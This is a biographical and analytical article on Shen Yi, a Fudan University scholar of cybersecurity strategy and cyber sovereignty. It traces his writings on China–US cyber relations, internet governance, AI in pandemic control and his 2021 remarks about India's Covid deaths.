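# Shen Yi: the career of a Fudan University scholar of cyberspace governance

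## Education and early research at Fudan, to 2012

Shen Yi (沈逸) is a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies cybersecurity strategy and the international rules for cyberspace, mostly as they affect relations between China and the United States. Fudan's staff database lists him as a professor and doctoral supervisor at the School of International Relations and Public Affairs (SIRPA). By September 2020 he also directed the university's cyberspace governance centre, according to the byline of Shen (2020), *新冠疫情背景下的大国战略博弈与网络空间安全态势*, a text on the pandemic and cybersecurity.

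Shen belongs to the Department of International Politics at SIRPA (国际关系与公共事务学院), whose departments also include public administration. Fudan's English profile of him lists his research areas as information technology and international security, the links between information technology, media and diplomacy, and national information security strategy.

Shen Dingli (沈丁立), another Fudan specialist in China–US relations, has the same surname. He took a doctorate in physics at Fudan in 1989 and went on to arms control research at Princeton. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine on China, he became a professor and associate dean at Fudan's Institute of International Studies. The two men sometimes appear in the same documents, so one's work could be mistaken for the other's.

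### Cyberspace governance and the dispute around 2010

Cyberspace governance means making rules and institutions for the internet, on matters ranging from technical addresses to security and the conduct of states. Cai Cuihong, a colleague of Shen's at Fudan's Center for American Studies, divided the subject into three layers in *网络空间的中美关系* (2012), an article on China–US relations in cyberspace. The structural layer consists of domain names, IP addresses and the settlement of charges between networks. The functional layer covers issues such as spam, privacy and authorised access. The cultural layer concerns what people publish and read, and Cai expected it to matter more as the internet spread.

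The United States had a long lead on the structural layer. Organisations acting under US government authority managed the root servers, the domain name system and the allocation of addresses, and in June 2005 the US Commerce Department announced that it planned to keep its oversight permanently. China started late and, in Cai's assessment, was in a weak position.

The Chinese government's answer was cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state has authority over the internet within its territory and an equal say in global rules. A white paper of 8 June 2010, quoted in *中國的“互聯網主權”論* by RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, contains an early official statement of this principle. According to the paper, the internet inside China falls under Chinese sovereignty, and other countries should respect that. Foreign citizens and companies could use the internet in China but had to obey Chinese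 law there. RTHK describes the white paper as the government's most detailed response to its dispute with Google, which had pulled out of the mainland search market a few months earlier.

As Cai explains the principle, the state holds the highest authority over the production, circulation and sale of information in its territory. It also decides for itself how to take part in international exchanges of information, and may act to protect its interests when another state harms them. In September 2011, China tried to bring this principle into international rules by submitting a draft code of conduct for information security to the UN General Assembly with Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The draft called on states to combat information that promotes terrorism, separatism or extremism, as well as the very broad category of information that undermines the political, economic or social stability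 of other countries.

American policy in the same years was called "internet freedom". Goldsmith (2018), in *The Failure of Internet Freedom*, dates the agenda from Bill Clinton's second term to the end of the Obama administration and concedes that the phrase was always hard to define. Goldsmith reduces it to two principles, that governments should not regulate the internet and should not censor it. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton gave the best-known statement of the policy in a speech in late January 2010. According to the discussion paper *Networked authoritarianism in China and beyond*, she presented a single, free and open global internet as a precondition of freedom and democracy in this century.

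In February 2011 Clinton announced 25 million dollars for tools to help people in repressive states get around online censorship. The Congressional Research Service's *China, Internet Freedom, and U.S. Policy* (2012) describes a widening range of programmes that also included privacy protection, online security and training civil society groups to use the web for communication, organising and advocacy.

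The two positions conflicted over software that defeats government internet filters. If a government has the right to decide what circulates on its domestic internet, then a foreign government that pays for such software is interfering in its affairs, but if people everywhere have a right to uncensored access, the filters violate that right and the software is a remedy. Shen joined this debate in his early publications, mainly by studying American strategy.

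### Doctorate and a year at Georgetown

Shen received his doctorate from Fudan's Department of International Politics in 2005, according to the author note in Shen (2016), *网络安全博弈与中美战略关系稳定*, a Fudan report on cybersecurity and the stability of China–US relations. The note, the English profile and the staff database do not list his earlier degrees, thesis topic or supervisor, and no other reliable source does.

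An item of 30 October 2009 in SIRPA's research newsletter, *科研简报* (2009), describes Shen as a young teacher at the school whose field was information technology and international security. He had just spent a year as a postdoctoral visitor at Georgetown University in Washington, so the visit ran from roughly 2008 to 2009. The item does not name his host department or funder. The date of his appointment at SIRPA is unknown, and so is what he did between 2005 and the visit.

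### The October 2009 seminar

On 13 October 2009 Shen presented the results of his year at Georgetown at a SIRPA seminar on information security and "non-traditional factors" in China–US strategic relations. The newsletter's account, about two pages long, refers to him in the third person, but the credit line names him as the contributor. It is therefore a fair guide to what he wanted colleagues to take from the talk, though not to how they received it.

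He opened with the unrest in Iran that summer, nicknamed the "Twitter revolution", as evidence of how important information security had become to American foreign strategy. He also cited the role of new media in the disturbances in Tibet in March 2008 and in Xinjiang in July 2009, foreign press coverage of Chinese hackers as a danger to US national security, and American military thinking about "network-centric warfare". He then asked whether what he called information management, a term that covered both surveillance and the control of content, was legitimate, possible and necessary. He saw the practice as raising tensions between sovereignty and human rights, and between national security and personal privacy.

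Much of the first half was a history of surveillance in the United States. Shen argued that the demand for intelligence after the Second World War gave the US government the power to look into its citizens' private lives, despite the First Amendment and the country's liberal principles. His Cold War examples included Watergate and Operation Shamrock, a secret programme for collecting telegrams. The exposure of Watergate led to some restraints on the government. According to Shen, the state regained the initiative after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush lifted the ban in the 1978 foreign intelligence law on eavesdropping on US citizens, despite protests from civil liberties groups. (The 1978 law actually required a court order for such surveillance rather than banning it outright.) He ended the history with President Obama's new "cyber czar", whose job, as Shen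 described it, was to coordinate network security, pool the government's information resources and prepare for cyberwar.

Shen sorted this American strategy into three levels, each with its own goal:

- Defence aims to prevent attacks on critical information infrastructure.
- Control aims at effective monitoring of particular types of information activity within a particular range.
- Shaping aims to establish norms of online behaviour that meet particular standards, including control over the content of information and the direction in which it flows.

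He illustrated the scheme with Carnivore, an email monitoring system that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had run amid a domestic dispute over privacy. The scheme matters for his later work because it treats wiretapping and the promotion of online norms as parts of one strategy. Under it, a campaign for internet freedom would count as shaping, and so as part of American security policy, whatever its moral case. American strategy was also the subject of his 2013 book.

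The second half of the seminar turned to China–US relations and explained the title. Specialists commonly use "non-traditional" for security problems other than war between states, and Cai applies the word to cybersecurity in that sense. Shen instead used it for how each side reads the other's strategic intentions and how far each trusts the other. He defined a strategic relationship by the overall "image" one country holds of another, because this image governs how it interprets the other's behaviour and sets the tone of its policy. He thought the American image of China owed something to both an ideological legacy and real conflicts of interest.

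He used three examples to show that the US government was trying to spread democratic values through the internet: a passage on building the infrastructure of democracy in Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy, Hillary Clinton's 2009 speech at New York University on new media and public diplomacy, and again the events in Iran. As a result, Beijing kept wondering whether Washington had ever given up the idea of using the internet for subversion and infiltration, and Washington kept wondering whether Beijing was planning an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks.

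According to Shen, two things made these suspicions worse. Both sides tended to prepare for the worst, which led them to overestimate the opponent and seek an overwhelming advantage or an "ultimate weapon". Managing information across borders was also extremely complicated. On this point he cited the Green Dam affair of 2009, in which a Chinese plan to put filtering software on new personal computers met strong opposition, as a case of competing narratives and of decision-making in a crisis. He closed with the worry that somebody might one day mistake a chance hacking incident for the start of a cyber Pearl Harbor.

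Nearly all the evidence in the talk concerns American conduct, and Shen treated Chinese hacking as a theme of foreign media rather than something to investigate. His conclusion was more even-handed. He described a danger that came from misjudgment on both sides, and he treated the loss of a basis for long-term cooperation as harmful to both.

### The articles of 2010 and the "offensive" strategy

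Two journal articles by Shen followed within a year, and Cai's footnotes confirm both. 网络安全与中美安全关系中的非传统因素, "Cybersecurity and non-traditional factors in China–US security relations", appeared in the July 2010 issue of *International Forum* (国际论坛). Its title is that of the 2009 seminar with "cybersecurity" in place of "information security" and "security relations" in place of "strategic relations", so the article very probably grew out of the talk. Cai cites it for the claim that, from 2007, leading media in the United States and other Western countries began almost in unison to play up a Chinese hacker threat, and that they equated attacks from China with attacks backed by the Chinese government. The distinction is sound in principle, because tracing an attack to a country does not establish who ordered it, but it does not show that the government was not involved in any particular case.

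The other article, 数字空间的认知、竞争与合作 ("Perception, competition and cooperation in digital space"), appeared in the second issue of *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论) for 2010. Its subtitle places cybersecurity within the framework of China–US strategic relations. Cai cites it for China's concern that "back doors" left in American operating systems could seriously threaten the country's national security. The same passage describes American fears, including that China would use network attacks to make up for its military inferiority, but Cai cites Shen only for the Chinese concern. Cai concludes that the two countries needed strategic trust to escape a spiral of suspicion, which is close to the position Shen had taken in 2009. Because Cai and Shen were colleagues, the citations are better evidence of a shared outlook at Fudan than of Shen's influence in the wider field.

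He also published an article in the winter 2010 issue of *Public Diplomacy Quarterly* (公共外交季刊), on pages 31 to 36. Fudan's online staff database lists this article under the title of a paper on breaking down butyl acetate with ultraviolet lamps. The database attaches natural-science titles to a number of his entries, so the journals themselves are a more reliable source for titles.

One title in his list that clearly fits his field is 应对进攻型互联网自由战略的挑战, "Answering the challenge of an offensive internet freedom strategy". Its subtitle refers to competition and cooperation between China and the United States in the global information space. The article's journal and year remain unconfirmed, but its vocabulary suggests a date after Clinton's speech of January 2010, when internet freedom became a prominent theme of American diplomacy. The title also outlines his position that American policy on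 internet freedom is an offensive strategy and that China needs to respond to it. The subtitle leaves room for cooperation, as the 2009 talk had done.

US officials rejected the description. According to a report by Fontaine and Rogers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they insisted that the policy supported "freedom of the Internet, not freedom via the Internet", meaning that Washington wanted people to be able to connect and speak and was not using the network to change other countries' governments. But Fontaine and Rogers also note that the US government had avoided fully explaining its motives, which makes the assurance hard to rely on. Clinton's speech of February 2011 weakened it further. According to Cai, she named China among the countries that restricted the internet and warned that such states would suffer economically and risk unrest like that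 in Egypt and Tunisia.

"Offensive" is thus a defensible word for the policy's effect on a government that depends on filtering, since software that defeats the filters weakens its control whatever the donor intends. The word needs more support as a claim about American intentions. Shen's examples from 2009 show that officials hoped the internet would spread democratic values, but they don't show a plan to bring down the Chinese government.

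## A book, a research centre and access to policymakers, 2013 to 2016

Cybersecurity became one of the main disputes between China and the United States in little more than a year. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report that traced a long hacking campaign to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. On 5 June the *Guardian* began publishing disclosures from Edward Snowden, who had worked for American intelligence, about US surveillance of the world's networks. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for allegedly stealing secrets from American companies. In *中美网络安全战略博弈*, Zhu Qichao (2014) described the war of words between the two governments that year as white-hot.

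According to Zhou Qi and Wang Xiaofeng's *网络安全与中美新型大国关系* (2013), the Chinese and American presidents stated their positions on cybersecurity when they met in California in June 2013, and a joint working group first met in Washington in July. Beijing suspended the official dialogue in response to the indictment. Shen had been writing about these suspicions since 2009, and both governments now treated them as urgent.

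### The 2013 book and the new centre

Shen's monograph 《美国国家网络安全战略》 (*US National Cybersecurity Strategy*) came out in 2013. His biographies list it without naming the publisher or describing the contents. The best available guide to its approach is the three-level scheme of American strategy from his 2009 seminar. It is unknown whether the book kept that scheme, or whether it came out too early to cover Snowden's disclosures.

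Shen published an article in *World Economics and Politics* (世界经济与政治) in 2014, on pages 144 to 155. Its real title is unconfirmed, because Fudan's staff database lists it as *Similarities and differences between specification and non-uniform specification*, another of the database's misplaced science titles. A biography in the April 2017 newsletter of the Shanghai Forum, an annual conference at Fudan, supports the attribution to the journal. According to the biography, he had also written for newspapers, including *Wenhui Daily* and *Oriental Morning Post* in Shanghai.

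More survives of a talk he gave on 20 January 2015, because the Chinese security company Antiy put his slides online. The title, 音调不定的号角, echoes *The Uncertain Trumpet*, the book in which the American general Maxwell Taylor argued for a nuclear strategy of "flexible response", and Shen borrowed Taylor's argument too. In January 1954 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer military provocation at places and with means of its own choosing. The policy depended on overwhelming superiority, so the threat became harder to believe as the balance of power shifted. The policy also left the United States to choose between losing a conventional war and starting a nuclear one. Flexible response was meant to fill the gap between those two outcomes with a full range of capabilities.

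Shen thought that cybersecurity strategy had reached a similar point. Traditional definitions, focused on keeping stored information confidential, intact and available, had pushed states towards something like massive retaliation. The newer threats he listed were more varied, and included terrorists who spread content online and inspire "lone wolf" attacks, politically motivated hackers, and cross-border networks with several purposes at once. A state therefore needed what he called a capability chain of preparation, shaping, response, recovery and evolution. Strategic stability would depend on a moving balance between the main powers' chains. He recommended that China redesign how it makes cybersecurity strategy and reallocate resources according to capability.

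The comparison works as an argument against relying on one crude threat, but less well as a theory of stability. Nuclear deterrence assumes that the victim knows who attacked, and Shen himself saw the difficulty of establishing an attacker's motives as a main source of mistrust.

The slides also contain the first trace of his research centre. They give his affiliation as Fudan's cybersecurity research centre (网络安全研究中心), with the character 筹 ("in preparation") after the name. By March 2016 he was deputy director of Fudan's cyberspace governance centre (网络空间治理研究中心). The two are probably the same project under a changed name. If so, the centre opened during those fourteen months, but no founding notice confirms the link or the date.

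### Other posts and invitations

By March 2016 Shen was also a special researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator. According to the April 2017 newsletter, he also directed the BRICS studies centre at the Fudan Development Institute, a policy research body within the university, but it is unclear when he took up that post. BRICS was then a group of five large emerging economies: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

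Shen attended the World Internet Conference, which China hosts in Wuzhen, each year from 2014 to 2016. In 2015 he spoke on cybersecurity at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, and took part as a Chinese scholar in the closed discussions of the eighth China–US Internet Industry Forum. It met at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle on 23 September, just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Xi posed there for a photograph with the heads of Chinese and American internet companies. Some of Shen's later judgments about unofficial diplomacy concern meetings like these.

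### The March 2016 report

Shen's 21-page report on cybersecurity and China–US strategic stability deals mainly with 2015, when relations over cybersecurity worsened sharply and then recovered. He begins with the reasons for American pressure since 2013. China was closing the gap in overall power, which made Washington anxious, and the United States had come to depend on its networks as critical infrastructure. American officials also believed that Chinese intelligence gathering online was helping China rise and that they still had the means to press Beijing to stop.

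He then describes the friction between the US and China in 2015. US officials and companies blamed Chinese hackers for breaches at the health insurer Anthem, an airline, and the Office of Personnel Management, which lost data on some 20 million government employees and contractors. The US government threatened sanctions on Chinese companies, and anonymous officials hinted at retaliating in cyberspace. A new Defense Department strategy gave the military a role in protecting civilian infrastructure from the most serious attacks.

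Shen's explanation for the deterioration has three parts:

- **Mistrust.** Investigators had become much better at tracing attacks, but technical evidence alone could not establish the attacker's motive, and the American media treated China as the default suspect.
- **Unclear standards.** The two countries had not agreed on what a state may do in cyberspace, and Washington applied whichever standard suited it.
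- **American domestic politics.** The State, Homeland Security and Commerce departments leaned towards dialogue, while Defense and Justice leaned towards pressure, so Beijing received contradictory signals.

The OPM breach is Shen's main example of the double standard. By his account, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the breach was passive intelligence collection, no different from what the United States did. Shen concludes that the US government was wrong to let the public confuse it with commercial theft, and accuses the government of doing so to win new powers at home and concessions from China. The distinction is good, and Clapper's testimony strongly supports it. But it does not answer the 2014 indictment, which alleged commercial theft. Shen calls such charges "so-called" and does not examine the evidence for them.

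He says the recovery came from finding ways around the deadlock. China had insisted that the United States drop the charges against the five officers before official talks could resume. American contacts replied through unofficial channels that the Justice Department had decided to bring the charges, that the administration could not interfere, and that no escalation would follow. Meanwhile the presidents kept talking, and research institutes continued their own dialogue. In late August 2015 the US national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited Beijing, and in early September Meng Jianzhu, a senior Chinese security official, led a delegation to the United States.

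At their summit that month, Xi and Obama agreed, among other things, to oppose the online theft of intellectual property, share information on malicious activity and set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime, which first met in December. Shen credits the outcome to three restraints: neither leadership wanted a showdown, the two internet industries depended on each other, and both countries had to consider how their conduct would affect the global network. He thinks Washington did not impose the sanctions it had threatened because of this concern for the global network and because it feared Chinese retaliation. He also considers the Chinese market an asset because, in his view, hardly any American company could resist it.

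From public documents, unofficial dialogues and UN talks, Shen concludes that the United States does not really reject cyber sovereignty, and that its dispute with China is over how far sovereignty extends. This is a more careful account than the usual one, in which China supports the principle and the United States opposes it. In Shen's account, Washington accepts a state's jurisdiction over infrastructure and companies on its territory, but does not want sovereignty to obstruct the flow of data across borders. Beijing puts sovereignty above data flows and stresses the right of technically weaker states to protect themselves through legislation. He identifies two other long-term disputes, over the limits of online espionage and over how each country pursues its own security. He sees the United States as inclined to act alone and in advance, and China as inclined to traditional self-defence.

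Shen expected most of 2016 to be fairly calm, but he called the calm short-lived and fragile and thought the opportunity it offered might end once a new American president took office in 2017. He expected the underlying conflict to last, because a growing China needed more freedom of action in cyberspace and a dominant United States wanted to restrict it.

Here Shen writes that respect for cyber sovereignty includes respect for a state's "reasonable" actions in cyberspace, such as gathering intelligence and developing the ability to attack. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because gathering intelligence often means entering networks in another state's territory, which sovereignty would seem to forbid. The claim makes more sense as a demand for parity, under which China may do these things if the United States does. That position is coherent, but it offers little protection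 to the weaker states on whose behalf China promotes the principle.

### Press quotations and the April 2016 symposium

Some of Shen's earliest known press quotations come from December 2015, after Xi opened the second World Internet Conference. Xi's speech set out four principles for global internet governance, the first of which was respect for cyber sovereignty. 新华网, the state news agency's website, asked several scholars to explain the speech in *习近平互联网三大要义,你get√到了吗*. Shen said that Xi had sketched a blueprint for a "Chinese view of the network", and that respect for sovereignty marked the dividing line between the old cyberspace and the new. He linked the principle's place at the top of the list to China's long-standing opposition to hegemony and to interference in other countries' affairs. The piece contains no criticism from him or anyone else.

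Four months later, on 19 April 2016, Shen spoke in front of Xi at a symposium that Xi chaired in Beijing. Its subject was cybersecurity and "informatization", the official term for spreading information technology through the economy and government. Premier Li Keqiang and many senior officials attended. The official account, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Gives Speech at Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2016), names ten people who spoke before Xi, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Xiao Xinguang of Antiy and a researcher from a military institute. It lists Shen last, as deputy director of Fudan's cyberspace governance centre. Only he and Xie Xinzhou of Peking University came from universities.

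There is no record of what Shen told the meeting. The official account lists the speakers' topics without matching them to names, and none is clearly about international governance or the United States. But the list seems to follow the speaking order, since the duties of internet companies appear where Ma's topic would be and new media appears where Xie's would be. If so, Shen may have spoken about the last item, central planning of security technology, but this is a guess.

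His recorded words come from a meeting two days later, where the Cyberspace Administration invited some of the participants to share what they had learned. According to Kankanews (2016), a Shanghai news site, he said that Xi's speech had clearly outlined China's grand strategy for the internet, and called it a hard mission and an unprecedented opportunity for everyone. Such praise was common, and 人民日报 (2016), the Communist Party's newspaper, collected similar reactions from the founder of Xiaomi, the mayor of Shenzhen and the head of Microsoft's research and development in Asia. Shen's comment therefore reveals little about his own views.

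The invitation shows that the organisers thought Shen suitable to address the country's leaders, a notable mark of standing for an associate professor, but it is weak evidence that he influenced policy. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) told government departments to study everyone's suggestions and adopt what they could, but he did not credit any proposal to Shen. The advice he mentioned from experts or "comrades" concerned data sharing and alliances between companies and researchers. The passage closest to Shen's field, on cyber sovereignty and competition between large countries, repeated the principles Xi had already announced in December. Showing influence would require a proposal by Shen that predates a decision and a sign that officials drew on it, and neither has been found.

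### The IANA transition

Shen's reasoning about shared resources is clearest on the IANA transition. IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, maintains the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .cn, and allocates blocks of internet addresses to regional registries. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, ran IANA under a US government contract. In March 2014 the government announced it would give up its oversight, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The handover took place on 1 October 2016.

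In May 2016 Shen chaired a roundtable at Fudan, where he started from a UN working group's 2005 report. According to the Shanghai Forum's summary of the roundtable, the group found that the US government had unilateral jurisdiction over the root zone and its servers. (The summary places the 2003 conference that led to the group in Tunis, but it met in Geneva.) Shen objected that the internet is obviously public in character. People everywhere depend on its core resources, so one state's jurisdiction over them raises a question of legitimacy even if that state behaves well.

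He called the transfer and the reform of ICANN "symbolic". Even after Washington's contract ended, he explained, ICANN would have to decide whether seats and power should follow technical strength or numbers of people. When ICANN began in 1998, the countries with the strongest internet technology also had most of the users. By 2016 China and India had enormous numbers of users, but American and European companies still dominated the industry and the technical community. A system that rewards expertise would go on favouring the countries that already had most of it.

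He saw some value in the symbolism. In the March report he had described the transfer plan as an important step towards fairer global governance. The unsigned programme text for a panel he chaired in 2017 also welcomes the end of almost twenty years of American monopoly, but it warns that continuing American control of cyberspace lay behind the handover. ICANN remained a Californian corporation under American law, so the complaint about jurisdiction, taken literally, still applied after the contract ended.

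In *Speak Outline of China Internet Space Security Development Report (2015) Release Conference* (Shen, 2016), posted that June, Shen said that the current order favoured the United States, but that a network with many centres has some natural tendency to work against hegemony. He saw China's part in changing that order as a step from being a participant in the international system to being one of the powers that shape it.

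The rival view is the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups govern the internet alongside governments. Its supporters point out that private operators run most of the networks and that engineers understand what keeps them compatible. They argue that if governments controlled the naming system, their political disputes could break it up, and some would censor. Their remedy for American oversight was to end the US government's special role without giving other governments a share of it.

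The new ICANN rules partly supported this view. Han Liyun of the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain, told the same roundtable that a new "Empowered Community" could reject ICANN's budget and remove any director except the chief executive. Han also asked who would supervise the community. Shen's point about numbers also weakens the case for the model, because open participation favours those with money, expertise and good English. But it does not justify cyber sovereignty. Equal votes for states would give China no more weight than a country with a few thousand users. It is also doubtful that a government that filters the internet represents the people whose access it restricts.

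Some Chinese participants in the debate looked for a compromise. Qu Xiangyu reported in the *Global Times* in 2016 that Hao Yeli, a strategist at a Chinese policy association, thought states, citizens and the international community each ignored the interests of the other two. Hao proposed dividing cyberspace into foundational, application and core layers and treating each differently. After the handover, the practical problem for China was how to use the new system. At Shen's 2017 panel, Chu Nan, also of the China Internet Network Information Center, listed among the unsettled questions how China's internet community could take part effectively in ICANN.

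## Professor, centre director and media commentator, 2017 to 2026

A biography in the April 2017 Shanghai Forum newsletter lists Shen as an associate professor and deputy director of the cyberspace governance centre. By 23 July 2020 he was a full professor and the centre's director, and he also headed a second Fudan body, the research base on the international governance of cyberspace (网络空间国际治理研究基地). All three titles appear in the author note to an essay he published that day in the *Xinmin Evening News*, a Shanghai newspaper. No announcement of his promotion or his appointment as the centre's director has come to light, so the exact dates are unknown.

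### The research base

The origin of the research base is better documented. On 5 July 2018, ten universities sent representatives to a ceremony in Beijing for the first batch of such bases, according to Tongji University (2021), one of the ten. They also included Tsinghua, several universities known mainly for engineering, and the People's Public Security University, which trains police officers. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education made the selection, according to the Fudan Development Institute (FDDI). FDDI "incubated" the Fudan base, which opened later with Shen as its director.

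FDDI has set the base the broad aims of bringing together government, companies, universities and research institutes, widening international cooperation, and becoming a credible international think tank. FDDI calls the base the International Research Institute of Global Cyberspace Governance in English, which is easy to confuse with the centre's English name, the Research Centre for the Governance of Global Cyberspace. Shen's biographies list the two separately, but it is unclear whether they have separate staff or budgets.

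It is also unclear what the centre or the base has produced, as no report or paper series issued under either's own name since 2017 has surfaced. One visible product is the panel Shen chaired at the 2017 Shanghai Forum, with the centre as a partner. The panel's unsigned programme text calls for China to bring other Asian countries into internet governance and recommends an "Asian spirit" of tolerance and coexistence to overcome exclusive competition. That idea is too vague to settle any dispute over the internet, and it rests on the assumption that Asian governments want much the same thing.

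The selection shows that the regulator and the ministry trusted Fudan with this subject. It also gives Shen a reason to be careful, because his base owes its status partly to the regulator, which writes and enforces China's internet rules. He has not criticised those rules in any of his known public statements since 2018.

An undated English biography from PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels policy news site, also calls Shen "Director of the Chinese Association for Cybersecurity". This probably means that he sat on the association's governing council, not that he headed it. Chinese associations call an ordinary council member a 理事, which English texts often translate as "director", while the head is usually a 理事长 or 会长. This reading can't be confirmed without the Chinese original. The same biography lists him as a non-resident researcher at the "China Cyberspace Institute", probably the Chinese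 Academy of Cyberspace Studies, where he had held a similar post in 2016.

### From expert source to commentator

Shen's confirmed publications from these years are mostly short. Fudan University's staff database lists a three-page article from 2021 in *People's Tribune* (人民论坛), a current affairs magazine, but again under a misplaced science title, so its subject is unknown. His known longer works all date from before 2017, though he may have written academic articles since then that are missing or mislabelled in the database.

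Shen had already contributed to Shanghai newspapers before 2017, and the same database lists his essay 情报搜集离我们很近 ("Intelligence gathering is close to us"), which starts from the diplomatic cables released by WikiLeaks. His range of subjects and his tone later changed. In 2015 and 2016 reporters mostly quoted him as a specialist who could explain a speech by Xi Jinping. By 2021 foreign newspapers were quoting his own posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, about a subject unrelated to the internet.

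The Chinese title of a talk Shen gave in September 2020 on the pandemic and cybersecurity labels him an "ISC+战略up主". An "up主" is someone who uploads videos, a term popular on the video site Bilibili, so "战略up主" means roughly "strategy video creator". The title of the English version, Shen's *The Strategic Game among Major Powers and the Cyberspace Security Situation* (2020), translates the full label as "Content Curator on ISC Strategy". ISC is probably the Internet Security Conference, a Chinese industry event, which may have invented the label for its own speakers. If so, the label does not show that Shen had a video channel.

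His television work is easier to confirm. In July 2023 he spoke to CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, after officials at a cybersecurity meeting in Beijing had received new instructions from Xi. According to FDDI's *沈逸教授接受CGTN采访谈中国网络空间治理* (2023), he called the digital economy one of the most important engines of the national economy and said China had to balance security with development. He was playing the same role as in 2015, this time for a foreign audience, and kept close to the official line.

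It is unclear how much Shen has published in the *Global Times*, a nationalist party newspaper, or on Guancha (观察者网), a Shanghai news and opinion site, or how much work he has done on Bilibili. No reliable, dated count of his followers is available for any platform, so any estimate of his audience is a guess.

### The July 2020 essay on AI and the pandemic

Shen's fullest known statement on AI is the *Xinmin Evening News* essay. In it Shen (2020), in *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍*, asks how countries should weigh security and privacy against effective government. He begins with globalisation. Before the pandemic, he writes, people had taken an idealised view of it, as in Thomas Friedman's book *The World Is Flat*, and had forgotten that it spreads risks as well as wealth. The internet had grown fastest in poorer regions but still reached about 90 per cent of people in North America and only 42 per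 cent in Africa. (He puts the worldwide share at 62 per cent, but his total of 4.57 billion users was nearer 59 per cent of the world's population.)

He then argues that we should ask how people and machines can complement each other, rather than whether machines will replace people. His main evidence is the United States, which invented the internet and leads in technology and capital. With under 5 per cent of the world's population, it had 26 per cent of confirmed Covid cases and 23 per cent of deaths. Shen concludes that AI and big data only make better government possible, and that people, and sovereign states able to organise them, determine whether it happens.

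Shen groups the technology's uses under the three standard tasks of epidemic control: containing the source of infection, cutting off transmission and protecting vulnerable people. Phone data can show where an infected person has been. Algorithms can help doctors read medical scans and identify cases sooner, and can pick out close contacts for quarantine. Drones can remind people to keep their distance. Shen also counts the less direct benefits of delivery services, online teaching and entertainment, which made staying at home possible and easier to bear.

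China's health codes were phone-based passes that showed whether a person could travel or enter a building. Shen says that combining them with centralised use of phone location data greatly improved the government's performance but created new problems for data security and privacy. The European Union, by contrast, favoured a decentralised design. Phones exchanged random numbers over Bluetooth when they were near each other, and could later warn their owners of contact with an infected person without a central record of everyone's movements. Shen attributes this choice to Europe's history and culture, and says it gave up some effectiveness for stronger privacy.

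This is a fair description of the trade-off, and Shen does not treat the European preference as foolish. But he gives no figures on how many infections either system prevented. China's low case numbers also followed severe lockdowns. In the September talk, Shen himself said the whole country had entered "a state of de facto suspension" in the most extreme phase. The national totals therefore do not show how useful the health codes were.

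The American example has a similar limit. It is good evidence that advanced technology does not guarantee good results, but weaker evidence for the larger claim that the sovereign state is the decisive actor, since the United States is a sovereign state with great resources and, on Shen's account, it failed. He needs a theory of why some states use their tools well. In July he offered little beyond the phrase "governance capacity", which nearly restates the result.

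In September he offered a harsher explanation. He divided countries into those that put life first and those that put the economy first, and placed China in the first group. The United States, he said, had worried too much about the stock market and had devoted its energy to maintaining "its hegemony at sea" instead of saving people. He also quoted Bruce Aylward, a World Health Organization expert, on the speed of China's response, which is a plausible cause of the country's early success. The remark about naval hegemony is an accusation about priorities, and he gave no evidence that military spending or deployments had held back the American response.

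In the July essay, Shen asks how a government can trace people while protecting sensitive data, and how it can keep disease control from intruding too deeply into private life. These are the right questions, but Shen answers neither and proposes no limits on how long officials may keep the data or what else they may use it for. Those limits matter most in a centralised system, because officials can use the records that locate contacts to locate anyone else.

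He ends the essay with what he calls intelligent digital governance, a deep merging of AI and big data with the machinery of the state. He admits that this is one of the more optimistic of many possible outcomes. It would require fast flows of data across borders, the sharing of "strategic data resources" and growing trust between governments. In his 2016 report he had described Beijing as placing sovereignty above data flows. The two positions are compatible if states agree on which data may leave their territory and on what terms, but the essay does not discuss such terms.

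### The dispute over India's Covid deaths

Shen's best-documented appearance as a commentator came in May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid. On 1 May a Weibo account of the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees law enforcement, posted two pictures side by side. One showed the launch of a Chinese space station module, the other showed a mass cremation in India, and the caption was about the two countries lighting fires. India reported 401,993 new cases that day, then the highest daily figure of any country. According to The New Daily (2021), thousands of users criticised the post, and it disappeared after about five hours.

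Shen defended the comparison. China Digital Times, a website that archives and translates Chinese online debate, reported that he called it "very good". He used a crude sexual insult for India and told those who wanted to show their feelings to go there and burn firewood. The New Daily quoted him as writing that China should "show our fury to India". Relations between the two countries had been poor since soldiers from both died in fighting on their disputed border in 2020.

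Hu Xijin, then editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, disagreed publicly. He accepted that ordinary people could say what they liked, but thought official accounts should express sympathy for India and "hold high the banner of humanitarianism" to keep Chinese society on the moral high ground. He also thought the post had damaged China's standing in India, according to The New York Times' *Grim Image of India Prompts Debate Over China’s Swaggering Propaganda* (2021).

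Shen replied partly on practical grounds, asking whether "so-called expressions of sympathy" could achieve what Hu expected of them. He also used an old American joke, in which an 800-pound gorilla sleeps wherever it wants, to suggest that China could be more relaxed about using its strength.

The practical question is reasonable, since a message of condolence was unlikely to change India's position on the border. Hu may also have overstated the harm, as Madhurima Nundy of the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi told the New York Times that Indians were mainly angry at their own government. But doubts about sympathy do not justify mockery, because the commission could have posted nothing. Xi himself had sent condolences the week before, and the Chinese ambassador said that China had supplied more than 5,000 ventilators and 21,569 oxygen generators in recent months.

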